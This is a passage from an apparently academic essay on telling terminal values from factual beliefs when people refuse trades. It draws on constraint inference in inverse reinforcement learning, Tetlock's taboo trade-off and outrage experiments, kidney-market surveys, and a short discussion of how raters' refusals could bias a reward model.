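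An unrestricted search also forbids too much, because the demonstrations are most probable if everything the demonstrator didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related approach that penalises the size of the constraint set. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle, Scobee and Sastry's method correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the floor, but it also marked three clear squares as forbidden. If even one volunteer had stepped on the obstacle, the method could not have marked that square as forbidden.

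Later methods replace the list of forbidden squares with a learned cost function. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) proved that if the learner can multiply a cost by any positive number, learning a constraint is equivalent to learning a cost to subtract from the reward, which is close to ordinary reward learning. Their simpler method did as well as or better than earlier ones on a set of robot-control tasks. To keep training stable, they also tried limiting the size of the cost or penalising it on the demonstrator's path. With the penalty, the cost off that path can grow without limit, as Carla's *w* could.

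A constraint and a penalty can fit the same behaviour but lead to different actions when circumstances change. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two paths. The first has a reward of 2 but crosses an unsafe square, and the second has a reward of 1. An expert takes the second path. A learner can explain this choice by forbidding the square or by giving it a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the first path's total to 0.5. In a new environment, the rewards change to 2.5 and 0.5. The penalty reduces the unsafe path's total to 1, which is more than the safe path's 0.5, so a robot using the penalty crosses the square.

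In grid-world experiments by Yue and colleagues, policies based on learned penalties became unsafe when the rewards and the robot's movements changed. Policies based on learned constraints stayed safe, though the constraints took more data to learn. Yue and colleagues also prove that hard constraints carry over where the unsafe regions of the old and new environments overlap. This is a good reason to use constraints when crossing the square would be a disaster, but it doesn't show that the expert would refuse at every price. If Carla would accept payment at a benefit of 1,000, a learner that treated her refusal as a constraint would wrongly turn down that offer for her.

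A learned constraint also doesn't show which outcome the person is trying to avoid. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who must not hit a tree, and who therefore also avoids the danger zone, meaning every combination of position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. They prove that a driver trying to avoid only the tree behaves exactly like one trying to avoid the whole danger zone, so a learner can't tell from safe driving which constraint the driver has. In an idealised version of the method, the learner recovers the danger zone. That zone depends on the car, and one with better brakes could safely enter parts of it.

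Carla and Dov differ in the same way. Carla wants to avoid the sale itself, as the car must avoid the tree. Dov wants to avoid the end of free donation, which he believes legal payment makes inevitable. A learner that sees both refuse payment will record the same prohibition for both. If payment and free donation turned out to be compatible, Dov would have fewer choices to avoid, just as better brakes shrink the car's danger zone, but the learned prohibition would stay the same. Constraint learning can thus mistake means for ends, as reward learning does.

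Recent work has not removed this difficulty. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, judge each action by a single value that combines expected reward with expected safety. That may be enough for their aim, a policy that is neither reckless nor too cautious, but it does not distinguish the forbidden outcome from the steps that lead to it.

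### Averaging refusers with traders

Surveys usually collect too few answers from each person to fit a separate model, so analysts pool the answers. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 80 have a *w* of 9, like Ana and Ben, and 20 refuse every offer. Each person responds to benefits of 6, 9 and 12. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with one weight for everybody then gives a finite best estimate of about 9.9 for that weight.

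| Benefit offered | Expected acceptances | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 40 | 29 |
| 12 | 76 | 89 |
| 20 (not asked) | 80 | 100 |

The separation problem has disappeared only because the model uses one estimate for everyone, which is too high for the 80 traders and far too low for the 20 refusers. Adding a second parameter for how erratically people choose improves the fit, but the model still predicts that more than 99 of the 100 people would accept a benefit of 20.

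Environmental economists face the same problem when people refuse on principle to put a price on nature, and call these refusals protest responses. Chorus and colleagues note that many people believe plants and animals have rights and are therefore reluctant to trade them for money. The problem also arises outside environmental surveys. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (2021) reports that a high proportion of participants refused to take part in an exercise that asked them to price personal data.

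Analysts often drop protest responses before estimating an average. In the example, this would give the correct weight of 9 for the traders, but presenting it as the public's valuation would leave out a fifth of the public. People also give protest responses for different reasons. One person refuses to price a forest because he thinks it should not be for sale, and another because she expects the government to waste the money. Only the second would have reason to answer differently if she trusted the government more.

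A better approach is to let the model divide respondents into groups with different weights. In their second experiment, Smeele and colleagues asked 691 Dutch people about policies for making lower-quality donor organs fit for transplantation. The pooled model showed no sign of a taboo charge and implied that people would pay €2.93 a month to save 100 patients. A model with four groups fitted better. One group, about 16% of the sample, responded to the number of deaths but showed no reliable response to insurance premiums or patients' quality of life. Only this group showed any sign of a taboo charge, and the evidence for it was weak.

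For this group, the formula for willingness to pay gave −€7.07 per 100 lives saved. The estimate was too imprecise to rely on, and a negative value makes no sense for people who clearly wanted fewer deaths. Willingness to pay is the weight on lives divided by the weight on money, so it has no useful meaning when the weight on money is close to zero. These people may have held life sacred, or they may have ignored the premiums because they were small. Testing much larger premiums would help distinguish these explanations, but it couldn't prove that no amount of money would change a person's choice.

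### Fifty-five acceptable peace deals

Cavatorta, Groom and Sher applied a pooled model to an issue on which many people say they will not trade in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*. In spring 2022, 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis ranked possible peace deals. Each deal had eight components, including settlements, capital cities, prisoners and water, and each component either changed or stayed as it was, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. Each respondent ranked eight of them and then placed the status quo in the ranking.

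The model scores deal *j* by adding up the average worth *β* of each change it contains. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the respondent picks the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on. For *R* options in order of preference, the probability of the ranking is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{R} \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_{m=j}^{R} e^{V_m}}, \qquad V_j = \sum_k \beta_k x_{jk}$$

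Cavatorta and colleagues explicitly assume that respondents can trade the components of a deal against one another, and that each change is worth the same whatever else the deal contains. The status quo scores zero, so a deal is acceptable to a group if the values of its changes add up to a positive total. Fifty-five deals had positive totals for both groups.

Some of the evidence for compromise doesn't depend on these assumptions. In the raw rankings, 95% of Palestinians and 75% of Israelis ranked at least one of their eight deals above the status quo. The other 25% of Israelis ranked the status quo first. Some may have been defending a protected value, while others may have disliked the eight deals they saw or been content with things as they were.

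The 55 deals are acceptable only to an average member of each group. The researchers also separated Israelis who had been victims of the conflict, or knew someone who had, from other Israelis. They found 23 mutually acceptable deals for those with this experience (the paper's conclusion gives 29) and 99 for the others. Israelis with this experience disliked a freeze on settlements six times as much as those without it. The overall average hid this difference, and it could also hide a smaller group that would reject a freeze at any price.

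The individual rankings might reveal such people. Someone with a lexicographic objection to a freeze would rank every deal with a freeze below every deal without one. If four of a person's eight deals included a freeze, a random ranking would put all four at the bottom only 1 time in 70. But someone with a strong, finite dislike of a freeze could produce the same ranking, so the pattern would only suggest that a person holds a protected value.

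The result also conflicts less than it first appears with the refusals that Ginges and colleagues recorded. The refugees they studied most often refused to give up the right of return, which is not among the eight components. The deal with the largest joint gains makes four changes, including free movement and prisoner releases, but leaves settlements and Jerusalem as they are. A Palestinian who would never renounce East Jerusalem could still prefer this deal to the status quo, because it does not require them to renounce it.

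Israelis valued Palestinian recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state more than any other change, and all 55 deals include it. Cavatorta and colleagues emphasise the practical benefits of the most popular deals, but recognition is largely symbolic. In the earlier experiments, symbolic concessions reduced opposition among people with protected values. The 55 deals may therefore appeal partly because they ask people to trade away little for material gain. The survey predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed, so the number of acceptable deals may have changed.

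## What moral outrage reveals

Carla and Dov refuse every offer, so a model fitted to their choices can't tell them apart. But people who refuse such offers often get angry. If people felt outrage only when someone threatened something they valued for its own sake, a learner could treat an angry refusal as a sign of a terminal value and a calm one as a sign of a forecast about consequences.

Tetlock and colleagues ran five experiments on moral outrage. In their theory, outrage combines harsh judgments of someone's character, anger or disgust, and a wish to punish both the offender and anyone who lets the offender off. They expected people to feel outrage whenever someone puts a price on a sacred value. They also expected people to feel tainted after merely thinking about such a trade, and to engage in "moral cleansing" by reaffirming their values afterwards.

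### Activists judge what may be sold

Between 1991 and 1994 the researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups. They classified 12 of them as libertarians, 30 as conservatives, 34 as liberals and 14 as Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine exchanges, such as buying food or paying a house cleaner, and nine taboo ones, including selling votes, adoption rights or body parts for transplant, and paying someone else to serve one's jail sentence. They also judged whether anyone who would permit each exchange was, for example, kind or cruel.

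Routine exchanges averaged 2.68 on the combined outrage scale, and taboo ones averaged 4.48. The taboo exchanges angered conservatives, liberals and socialists but barely bothered libertarians. Routine exchanges offended socialists more than the other groups, and liberals objected more than conservatives did to paying doctors and lawyers.

These political groups disagree about facts as well as values. Tetlock and colleagues say libertarians think their opponents invent harms to third parties to justify regulation, and the libertarians' own comments showed anger at these "busy bodies". Marxists object to many ordinary market deals as exploitative, which is the kind of reason Ana gives. A libertarian might therefore be calm about kidney sales because she sees nothing wrong with selling an organ, or because she doesn't expect anyone to get hurt.

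The nine taboo exchanges may also provoke anger for different reasons. According to Tetlock and colleagues, most people insist that they would oppose auctioning adoption rights even if auctions placed babies with the families best able to care for them, which seems to reflect a terminal value. But Tetlock had found earlier that people qualify their opposition to organ sales when persuaded of certain facts. The outrage scale averages both kinds of case together.

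### The hospital director who thinks too long

In the second experiment, 228 people judged Robert, a hospital director who faced either a taboo or a tragic trade-off. In the taboo version, he could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend $1,000,000 on equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another boy. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after much thought.

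| Average outrage at Robert (1 to 7) | Easy, quick decision | Difficult, slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life against another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long deliberation made people angrier when Robert was weighing Johnny's life against money, and less angry when he was weighing one life against another. Even when he chose Johnny over the money, which most people considered right, outrage averaged about 3.4 if he had thought for a long time, compared with 1.51 if he had decided quickly.

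Someone who cares only about outcomes seems to have no reason to mind how long Robert thought, since Johnny lives either way. This result is therefore the experiments' best evidence that people can use outrage to enforce a rule about what others may weigh. But participants might also infer from Robert's slow deliberation that he nearly took the money and would take it next time. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that some participants did have this worry, which would be a forecast much like Dov's.

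The story also leaves out what the money would achieve. A participant who thought better equipment would save several other children would see a tragic trade-off where the researchers intended a taboo one. Robert's speed also always matched how hard he found the decision, so we can't tell which one bothered people.

### Cleansing after a forbidden thought

In the first experiment, the researchers measured moral cleansing by asking the activists how willing they would be to help fight a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before judging the list of exchanges and half afterwards. On a 7-point scale, liberals who answered before averaged 4.35 and those who answered afterwards averaged 5.68. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who liked the proposal, or to socialists, who strongly opposed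 it either way.

In the second experiment, people who had read about Johnny and the money were more willing to help an organ donation campaign (4.88) than people who had read about the two boys (4.06). They were especially willing when Robert had thought for a long time about the money, even if he then saved Johnny.

Tetlock and colleagues call this a "mere contemplation effect", because the participants had done nothing wrong and had only read about a forbidden trade. Another explanation they offer is that the list of exchanges may have convinced the activists that people who favour such sales are a serious political force, and the hospital story may have convinced readers that very sick people need more help. If so, the material changed what participants believed, and volunteering was a sensible response to a problem that now looked bigger.

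The second experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Both stories mention a shortage of donors, but the shortage is starker in the tragic one, where it leaves one of the boys without a liver. If people had volunteered because they sensed a greater need, more should have volunteered after the tragic story. The first experiment doesn't allow this comparison. In both experiments, people only said they would help.

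Cleansing was stronger when people had something to make up for. In the fourth experiment, students playing insurance agents set a fire insurance premium for a high-risk neighbourhood. Some then learned that 70% of its residents were Black. On learning this, liberals lowered their price by an average of $190 and other students by $22. The liberals who learned this were also keener to attend a rally for racial equality, and slightly keener to help look for a missing student, which had nothing to do with race. The manipulation explained 21% of the variation in cleansing, compared with 7% or 8% in the first two experiments.

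In a later study, *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, Rotella and Barclay (2020) replicated neither cleansing after bad behaviour nor moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well then behave worse. They studied cleansing after people's own misdeeds, so they did not test whether merely reading about a taboo trade has any effect.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2023) then pooled 111 experiments on licensing, with 19,335 participants. The effect was 0.61 standard deviations when someone observed the participants' initial good behaviour and only 0.14 when nobody did. The later published version, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), notes that many recent attempts to replicate licensing, some of them large, have failed. If cleansing works the same way, much of it may be meant for onlookers, but the pooled experiments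 did not measure that.

### Outrage over factual claims

Tetlock and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to testing whether outrage depends on a belief. They told 199 students about an insurance executive choosing where to sell home insurance. In three towns, 10% of houses suffered fire or burglary damage each year, and in three others fewer than 1% did. When the researchers added that 85% of the people in the risky towns were Black, liberals became more opposed to charging higher prices there. They were angriest at an executive who refused to sell in those towns at all.

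The researchers also asked about reasons. Liberals were more likely than the other students to say that the company should not use the risk figures, whether or not the figures were true. They were no more likely to dispute the figures or to claim that equal treatment would be more profitable in the long run. So these angry students did not show the wishful thinking that Baron and Spranca found among people with protected values.

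The liberals' anger did not depend on whether the figures were true, but this doesn't show that it expressed a terminal value, because it may have depended on a different fact. Tetlock and colleagues describe the objection as one to harming people who were already disadvantaged. A liberal who became convinced that risk-based prices would leave Black residents better off might drop it. A fact question is therefore useful only if it varies the fact that the anger might depend on, which here is how the prices affect Black residents.

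The fifth experiment involved no proposed trades. Some of the 225 students read claims about how the life of Jesus might have gone differently. One was that he would have had a different personality if Joseph had not believed the angel and had not helped raise him. Other students read claims with the same logic about ordinary people. Christian fundamentalists averaged 5.40 on the outrage scale for the religious claims and 3.31 for the ordinary ones. They also found the religious claims harder to believe.

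People can therefore feel outrage at a statement about cause and effect. If a researcher told Dov that payment would not harm free donation, he might react as angrily as Carla would to an offer of money. The researcher could easily take this anger to mean that the facts don't matter to Dov, although his whole position depends on them.

### Punishing to look trustworthy

Someone's outrage may also reveal something about them to other people. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) try to explain why people accept a loss to punish selfishness that did not affect them. In their model, some people are trustworthy partners and others are exploitative, and a stranger has to decide whom to deal with. Trustworthy people more often lose little by punishing, partly because the incentives that reward them for honesty, such as repeated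 dealings with the same people, also reward them for protecting others.

Let *b* be the stranger's potential gain from trustworthy people, multiplied by how common they are, and let *c* be the corresponding loss from exploitative ones. Let *q_T* and *q_E* be the chances that punishing is cheap for each type. If people punish only when it is cheap, the stranger gains by accepting punishers when

$$q_T\, b > q_E\, c$$

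Suppose *b* is 1, *c* is 2, and punishing is easy for 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones. Accepting everyone yields 1 − 2 = −1. Accepting only punishers yields 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so others benefit from trusting punishers, and people who can punish easily benefit from doing so.

The signal loses its value when a better one is available. Suppose people can also help others directly, and this is easy for 80% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones. If the ease of helping and the ease of punishing are independent, accepting people who punish but don't help yields 0.2 × 0.4 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = −0.1, so the stranger should now turn them away.

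Jordan and colleagues tested this with paired players on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The first player could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money. The second then decided how much money to entrust to the first, knowing what the first had done. When punishing was the only signal, 41% punished. Punishers were entrusted with 16 percentage points more of the money than non-punishers, and they returned 8 points more. When players could also help, only 30% punished, the extra trust shrank to 4 points, and punishers no longer returned more than non-punishers.

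The drop from 41% to 30% suggests that some people punish partly for their reputation. Their anger may still be sincere, because the punishers in the first condition really were more trustworthy. But Carla and Dov could both be trustworthy and both condemn kidney sales, so their condemnation is better evidence of their character than of their reasons.

Verbal condemnation may work similarly. *The impact of moral judgment on bystanders’ interpersonal trust* (2025) found that bystanders trust people who condemn a violation more than people who approve of it or stay neutral. They did not trust neutral people significantly more than approving ones, so someone with no firm view still has a reason to condemn. Verbal condemnation also requires a much smaller sacrifice than the fines in Jordan's game. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) points out that most evidence of public deference to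 sacred values comes from low-stakes settings, and argues that deference must decline as the stakes rise.

In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), cooperation fell when third parties could profit from punishing, and the payment changed how participants saw the social norm. An observer who wants to infer a moral value from a punishment therefore has to know what the punisher stood to gain.

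### Learning outrage from an audience

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) examined whether people learn to express outrage because others reward it. They trained a program that recognised outrage in tweets with 75% accuracy and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users expressed more outrage on days after their outraged tweets had received more likes and shares. The effect was small. For a user who normally got five likes and shares per tweet, getting ten for an outraged one predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day.

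Users whose contacts were more ideologically extreme also expressed more outrage, after adjusting for the users' own ideology. They responded less to likes, perhaps because they had already learned from their feeds what their contacts expected. But people who are often outraged may also seek out extreme contacts.

Two experiments with 120 people each dealt with this problem by randomly assigning participants to an imaginary network. Some saw a feed in which 75% of the tweets expressed outrage, and others saw only neutral tweets. Participants then repeatedly chose one of two tweets to post and could earn a bonus for likes. In the first experiment, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured an outraged tweet on their first choice by odds of about 5 to 1, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured a neutral one by 1.7 to 1. When likes then rewarded outrage, both groups posted more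 of it.

The random assignment shows that an audience can change which opinions people post. It doesn't show that the participants became angrier, since they were told to learn what the network liked and had a financial reason to do so. Brady and colleagues also stress that they measured expressions of outrage, not the emotion. Some evidence suggests that other people's views affect the emotion too. According to *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (2017), people feel more punitive when they think others condemn the same act.

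Tetlock and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that people would express most outrage when they had to answer to others who shared their beliefs. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, found a related pattern in 532,197 comments on online petitions. During waves of public anger, people who commented under their own names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. This could be because people want credit for condemning a wrongdoer, or because the most committed people are the most willing to sign their names.

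### What would calm each person down

Suppose Eva has no settled opinion about kidney payments but condemns them loudly because her friends do. She, Carla and Dov might all score 7 on an outrage scale when faced with a proposal to legalise payment, but they should react differently when circumstances change.

| Change | Carla | Dov | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial convinces all three that payment does not reduce free donation | Stays angry | Calms down | Follows her friends |
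| Nobody will ever see their answers | Stays angry | Stays angry | Calms down |
| Their friends come to favour payment | Stays angry | Stays angry | Calms down |
| A hospital considers payment at length, then rejects it | Angry that it considered payment | Angry only if he expects it to give in next time | Follows her friends |

Changing the facts distinguishes Carla from Dov, and changing the audience distinguishes both of them from Eva. Neither change alone identifies all three. Tetlock's experiments on outrage did not vary the audience, and Jordan's and Brady's did not vary what people believed about the consequences of a trade.

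Real people will also fit the table less neatly. Tetlock and colleagues think that sincere believers show more outrage in front of people who share their beliefs, so even Carla might sound calmer in private. And if Eva spends years among people who condemn kidney sales, she may come to feel the anger she once performed. Her private answers would then look like Carla's, and she might hold the same terminal value by then.

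### When raters refuse or punish a comparison

A reward model's training data may reflect the same ambiguous anger. Imagine raters compare two answers to whether a hospital should spend $1,000,000 on Johnny's transplant. Both recommend saving him, but one does so immediately and the other only after discussing what else the money could buy. If raters judge an AI system as people judged Robert, they will prefer the first answer. A system trained on many such choices would learn to avoid mentioning costs when a life is at stake, even if the raters would want a real hospital to consider them.

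Some raters may object to the comparison itself. If two answers about kidney prices offend a rater and she mentally takes 5 points off each, the gap between them stays the same. A Bradley–Terry model uses only that gap, so it can't detect her anger. Separate ratings of each answer would show the anger, but not the reason for it.

Other raters may skip the question. Suppose that 30 out of 100 raters refuse to compare an answer that supports payment with one that opposes it, and that 42 of the remaining 70 prefer the supportive answer. Dropping the refusals gives 60% support. Counting them as ties gives 57%, and counting them as votes against payment gives 42%. If people skip because they are outraged, dropping the refusals gives more influence to people like the libertarians in Tetlock's first experiment, who were not offended.

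An analyst could add a penalty for taboo trade-offs to the reward model, like the one Smeele and colleagues estimated, but it would combine Carla's principle, Dov's forecast and Eva's wish to fit in. The penalty might also change with the wording, since people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic (Tetlock, 2003, *Thinking the unthinkable*).

Developers can at least record refusals as a separate response and measure how much an audience affects them. They could tell a random half of the raters that their answers will be anonymous, then compare how often each half refuses. Pay matters too, because a rater who earns a bonus for agreeing with other raters is in much the same position as Brady's participants, who earned theirs by posting whatever the network liked.

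## Experiments that change the facts

Proof that payment leaves free donation intact would answer Dov's objection but not Carla's. Researchers can test for this difference directly by removing the factual basis for an objection and checking whether people still object. Some use a stipulation, asking people to suppose that something is true, and others provide real information. Both methods are easier to arrange than two clips that end in the same state, but both depend on what people actually come to believe.

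### Markets in organs and babies

*Coping With Trade-Offs* (Tetlock, 2000) reports studies of whether people oppose taboo markets out of pure feeling or because of what they think those markets would do. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results in a 2005 blog post, *Tetlock and Taboo*. About 90% of the people surveyed opposed markets in organs and in adoption. They complained mainly that the rich would get the organs and the babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that non-market solutions might exist.

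Tetlock then altered the proposal to meet these complaints. The poor would receive vouchers for organs or babies, everyone would have a high guaranteed minimum income, and every non-market method would already have failed. About 60% still objected.

Caplan's summary leaves it unclear whether the 60% is a share of everyone surveyed or only of the original opponents. If it is a share of everyone, 30 of every 90 opponents, or a third, dropped their objection. If it is a share of the opponents, 40% did. Either way, most opponents kept their objection after losing the reasons they had most often given for it.

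People who held out may object to the sale itself, as Ben and Carla do, or they may have a reason that was not among the common complaints the three changes addressed. Dov, for example, would have held out because none of the changes concerned free donation.

Some of the people who gave way may also have had a terminal objection. If every other method has failed, patients will die without a market, so the choice is between saving lives and protecting the dignity of the body. People tolerate this kind of tragic trade-off better than a taboo one. Ben, who counts the sale as a loss of 8, could accept a market if it were the only way to save many lives, even if he had never been wrong about anything. The 60% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many people object to the sale itself. Making the three changes one at a time would have helped, because only the guaranteed income directly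 addresses a fear like Ana's.

### Information about the organ shortage

In an experiment published in 2015, Elias, Lacetera and Macis gave people information instead of asking them to assume certain facts. They surveyed 3,417 US residents, some of whom first read about how regulated payments could ease the organ shortage. Support for payment was 52% among those who had not read this and 72% among those who had.

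So a fifth of the participants' positions depended on how much they knew, a large effect for a short text on a supposedly sacred subject. But the text was about the benefits of payment, so it worked like a better offer. Like a question about price, it can show who is willing to trade but can't distinguish Ana from Ben.

The three economists also surveyed 5,324 US residents and found that general information about the efficiency of markets had no effect on support for morally controversial ones. They took this to mean that people accept such markets only as the solution to a specific problem. In the same survey, women who had read about legalising prostitution became less supportive of regulated payments for organs. The text on prostitution gave them no information about organs, so it presumably changed what they associated with payment. An information experiment therefore needs a comparison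 group that reads a text similar in tone but without the relevant fact.

### How many extra kidneys it takes

Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2016), in *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, asked how large the gain in transplants would have to be before people accepted payment. They described a person's view of a system by a utility function *U(E, R)*. *E* is efficiency, here the number of kidneys the system would provide, and *R* is how repugnant the person finds it. The gain that makes up for a little more repugnance is

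$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -\frac{\partial U / \partial R}{\partial U / \partial E}$$

This ratio is large for someone who cares much more about morality than about supply. Someone with a protected value has no finite ratio, because they would not trade that value for any gain.

The 2,918 participants, all US residents recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, compared three systems. In the current one, donors receive nothing and a priority list decides who gets each kidney. In another, a public agency pays donors $20,000 and the same list applies. In the last, the patient pays the donor $20,000 privately, for example through insurance. Participants first rated each system on how coercive, exploitative, unfair to patients, unfair to donors and contrary to human dignity it was. They then chose among the systems three times, each time assuming that every system would yield a randomly chosen number of kidneys.

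| What the median participant would require | Public agency pays | Patient pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in yearly supply, as a share of demand | 6 points | 30 points |
| Extra kidneys a year | about 2,000 | about 10,000 |
| Reduction in the shortage | about 11% | more than 50% |
| Yearly savings for taxpayers | $250 million | $1.26 billion |

Varying the number of kidneys tests how large a gain people require before they accept a paid system. Comparing the two paid systems comes closer to testing which facts their objection depends on, because donors receive $20,000 in both. If people objected only to giving a donor money for a kidney, both systems should need about the same gain in kidneys to be accepted, but the private one needed five times as much. Participants rated the public system as fair to patients as the unpaid one, and the private system as highly unfair. Much of the objection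 to private sales therefore seems to concern who gets the kidneys.

However, the two systems differ both in who pays and in who gets the organ. Some participants may have disliked a patient buying a kidney from another person, regardless of who received it. Testing a system in which patients pay but the priority list still determines who gets the kidney would separate this objection from objections to how kidneys are allocated.

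The moral ratings also mix beliefs with values. A person might call private payment exploitative because she expects desperate people to sell, or because she thinks any purchase of a body part exploits the seller by definition. Elias and colleagues used the ratings to explain choices and did not try to change them. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment three weeks later, so the answers were fairly stable.

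*Paying for Kidneys?*, a later survey, found that about 18% of respondents would switch to favouring payment if it increased transplants enough. This is compatible with the median participant needing an increase of only 6 points. Suppose that, of 100 people, 45 favour payment whatever happens, 37 oppose it whatever happens, and 18 would favour it only if the increase were large enough. If we line them up from most to least favourable, the person in the middle is one of the 18. The median required increase then describes only that small group and is no guide to the views of the other 82.

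Elias and colleagues argue that pilot trials of payment for kidneys would inform the public debate. A trial would show the swing voters how many kidneys payment yields. It could also show whether poor donors are harmed and whether unpaid donation falls. Those results might matter more to people like Ana and Dov than the number of transplants.

### The dispute over genetically modified food

In 2016, Scott, Inbar and Rozin concluded that many opponents of genetically modified food would not respond to evidence, even though opponents usually cite risks to health or the environment, which look like forecasts that evidence could correct. In their survey of Americans, 64% opposed such food, and 71% of these opponents (45% of the whole sample) agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. The researchers classed these people as moral absolutists.

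Scott and colleagues also found that the absolutists were more easily disgusted than other participants. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers adjusted for how people rated the risks and benefits. If the objection comes from disgust at tampering with food, safety data would not address it.

But their question combines a question about trade-offs with a question about facts. "Whatever the benefits" tests whether the person would accept a trade, and "whatever the risks" tests whether the objection depends on harm. Someone like Carla would agree to both parts. Someone like Dov, who is certain that modified crops will ruin the soil, might also agree, because he can't take seriously the possibility that the risk is small. He would be agreeing to show how firmly he objects.

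Gray and Schein (2016) objected in *No Absolutism Here*, a commentary on the survey, that the case for absolutism rested on what people reported about themselves. In their reanalysis, perceived harm predicted the absolutists' moral judgments about 30 times better than disgust did. They added that moral judgments can rest on perceptions of harm even when those perceptions are wrong or resist evidence. They gave the example of abortion, which one side perceives as removing mindless cells and the other as murdering a baby.

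This weakens the inference from "evidence will not move them" to "the facts don't matter to them", because a person's view can rest on a factual prediction held so firmly that no study would change it. But the correlation in the reanalysis can't establish whether the perceived harm came before the condemnation. People who already condemn modified food may perceive more harm in it for that reason.

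Royzman and colleagues changed the facts in the question itself. In replies published in 2017 and 2020, they argued that fear of what the technology might do explains the opposition better than disgust does, and that most apparent absolutists drop their absolutism when harm is fully ruled out. If more than half of the absolutists in the original survey would also have dropped it, fewer than 23% of that sample were absolutists in the strict sense.

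The replies are strong evidence that the original figure is too high. It is harder to judge by how much, because stressing to people that there is no harm may also suggest to them that a reasonable person would now relent. Bartels and Medin found that answers were similarly sensitive to format, with people more willing to make trade-offs when given a series of numbers than when asked for a threshold.

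### Julie and Mark

The same argument had already taken place over a story about incest. In work from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, an interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these. Many ran out of reasons and still said it was wrong.

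Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He took it as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons afterwards. If he is right, a learner that treats the stated reasons as beliefs about means will usually be wrong.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, re-examined the story and found that participants tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless. A reader who thinks the secret will eventually damage the relationship has a good reason to disapprove, even though the story says otherwise. Once Royzman and colleagues took account of such doubts and of people's other moral reasons, very few participants counted as condemning the act for no reason.

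The story also specifies only how things turned out. A driver who runs a red light at night and hits nobody has still done something wrong, because they could not have known the junction was empty. Readers may similarly condemn Julie and Mark for taking a risk. To exclude this reason, the story would have to state that harm was impossible from the start and that the siblings knew it.

A person who accepts all of this and can say only "because they are brother and sister" need not be confused. Running out of reasons can be a sign of rationalising, but anyone defending a terminal value will also run out eventually, because a terminal value is where the chain of reasons stops. Ben would run out too if an interviewer kept asking him why organs should not be sold.

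### When people doubt what they are told

Disbelief makes a means look like an end. Suppose a researcher tells Ana that safeguards have cut the chance of exploitation to 10%. She had put it at 80% and is not sure that the safeguards would work. If she gives the researcher's figure a weight *λ* and her own figure the rest, the chance she assumes when she answers is

$$p' = (1-\lambda) \times 0.8 + \lambda \times 0.1$$

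With a benefit of 6 and exploitation counted as a loss of 10, payment scores 6 − 10*p′* for her.

| Weight on the researcher's figure | Chance of exploitation she assumes | Score for payment | How often she picks the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | −2 | 88% |
| 20% | 66% | −0.6 | 65% |
| 50% | 45% | +1.5 | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | +5 | less than 1% |

Ben picks the ban 88% of the time in every row. If Ana gives the figure a weight of 20%, she will still usually pick the ban, so a researcher who asks her once will probably record her objection as terminal. She favors payment more often than the ban only when the weight exceeds about 29%.

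In the Econlib comments on Caplan's post, Bob Hawkins objected that some people in Tetlock's study would find it hard to imagine that every non-market method had failed. A wrong answer about an imaginary world also has no consequences for the person who gives it. Hawkins suspected that many of the Americans who enlisted after Pearl Harbor would earlier have said that an attack on an obscure naval base was no reason for war, because they would have understood the words of the hypothetical without grasping what such an attack would be like.

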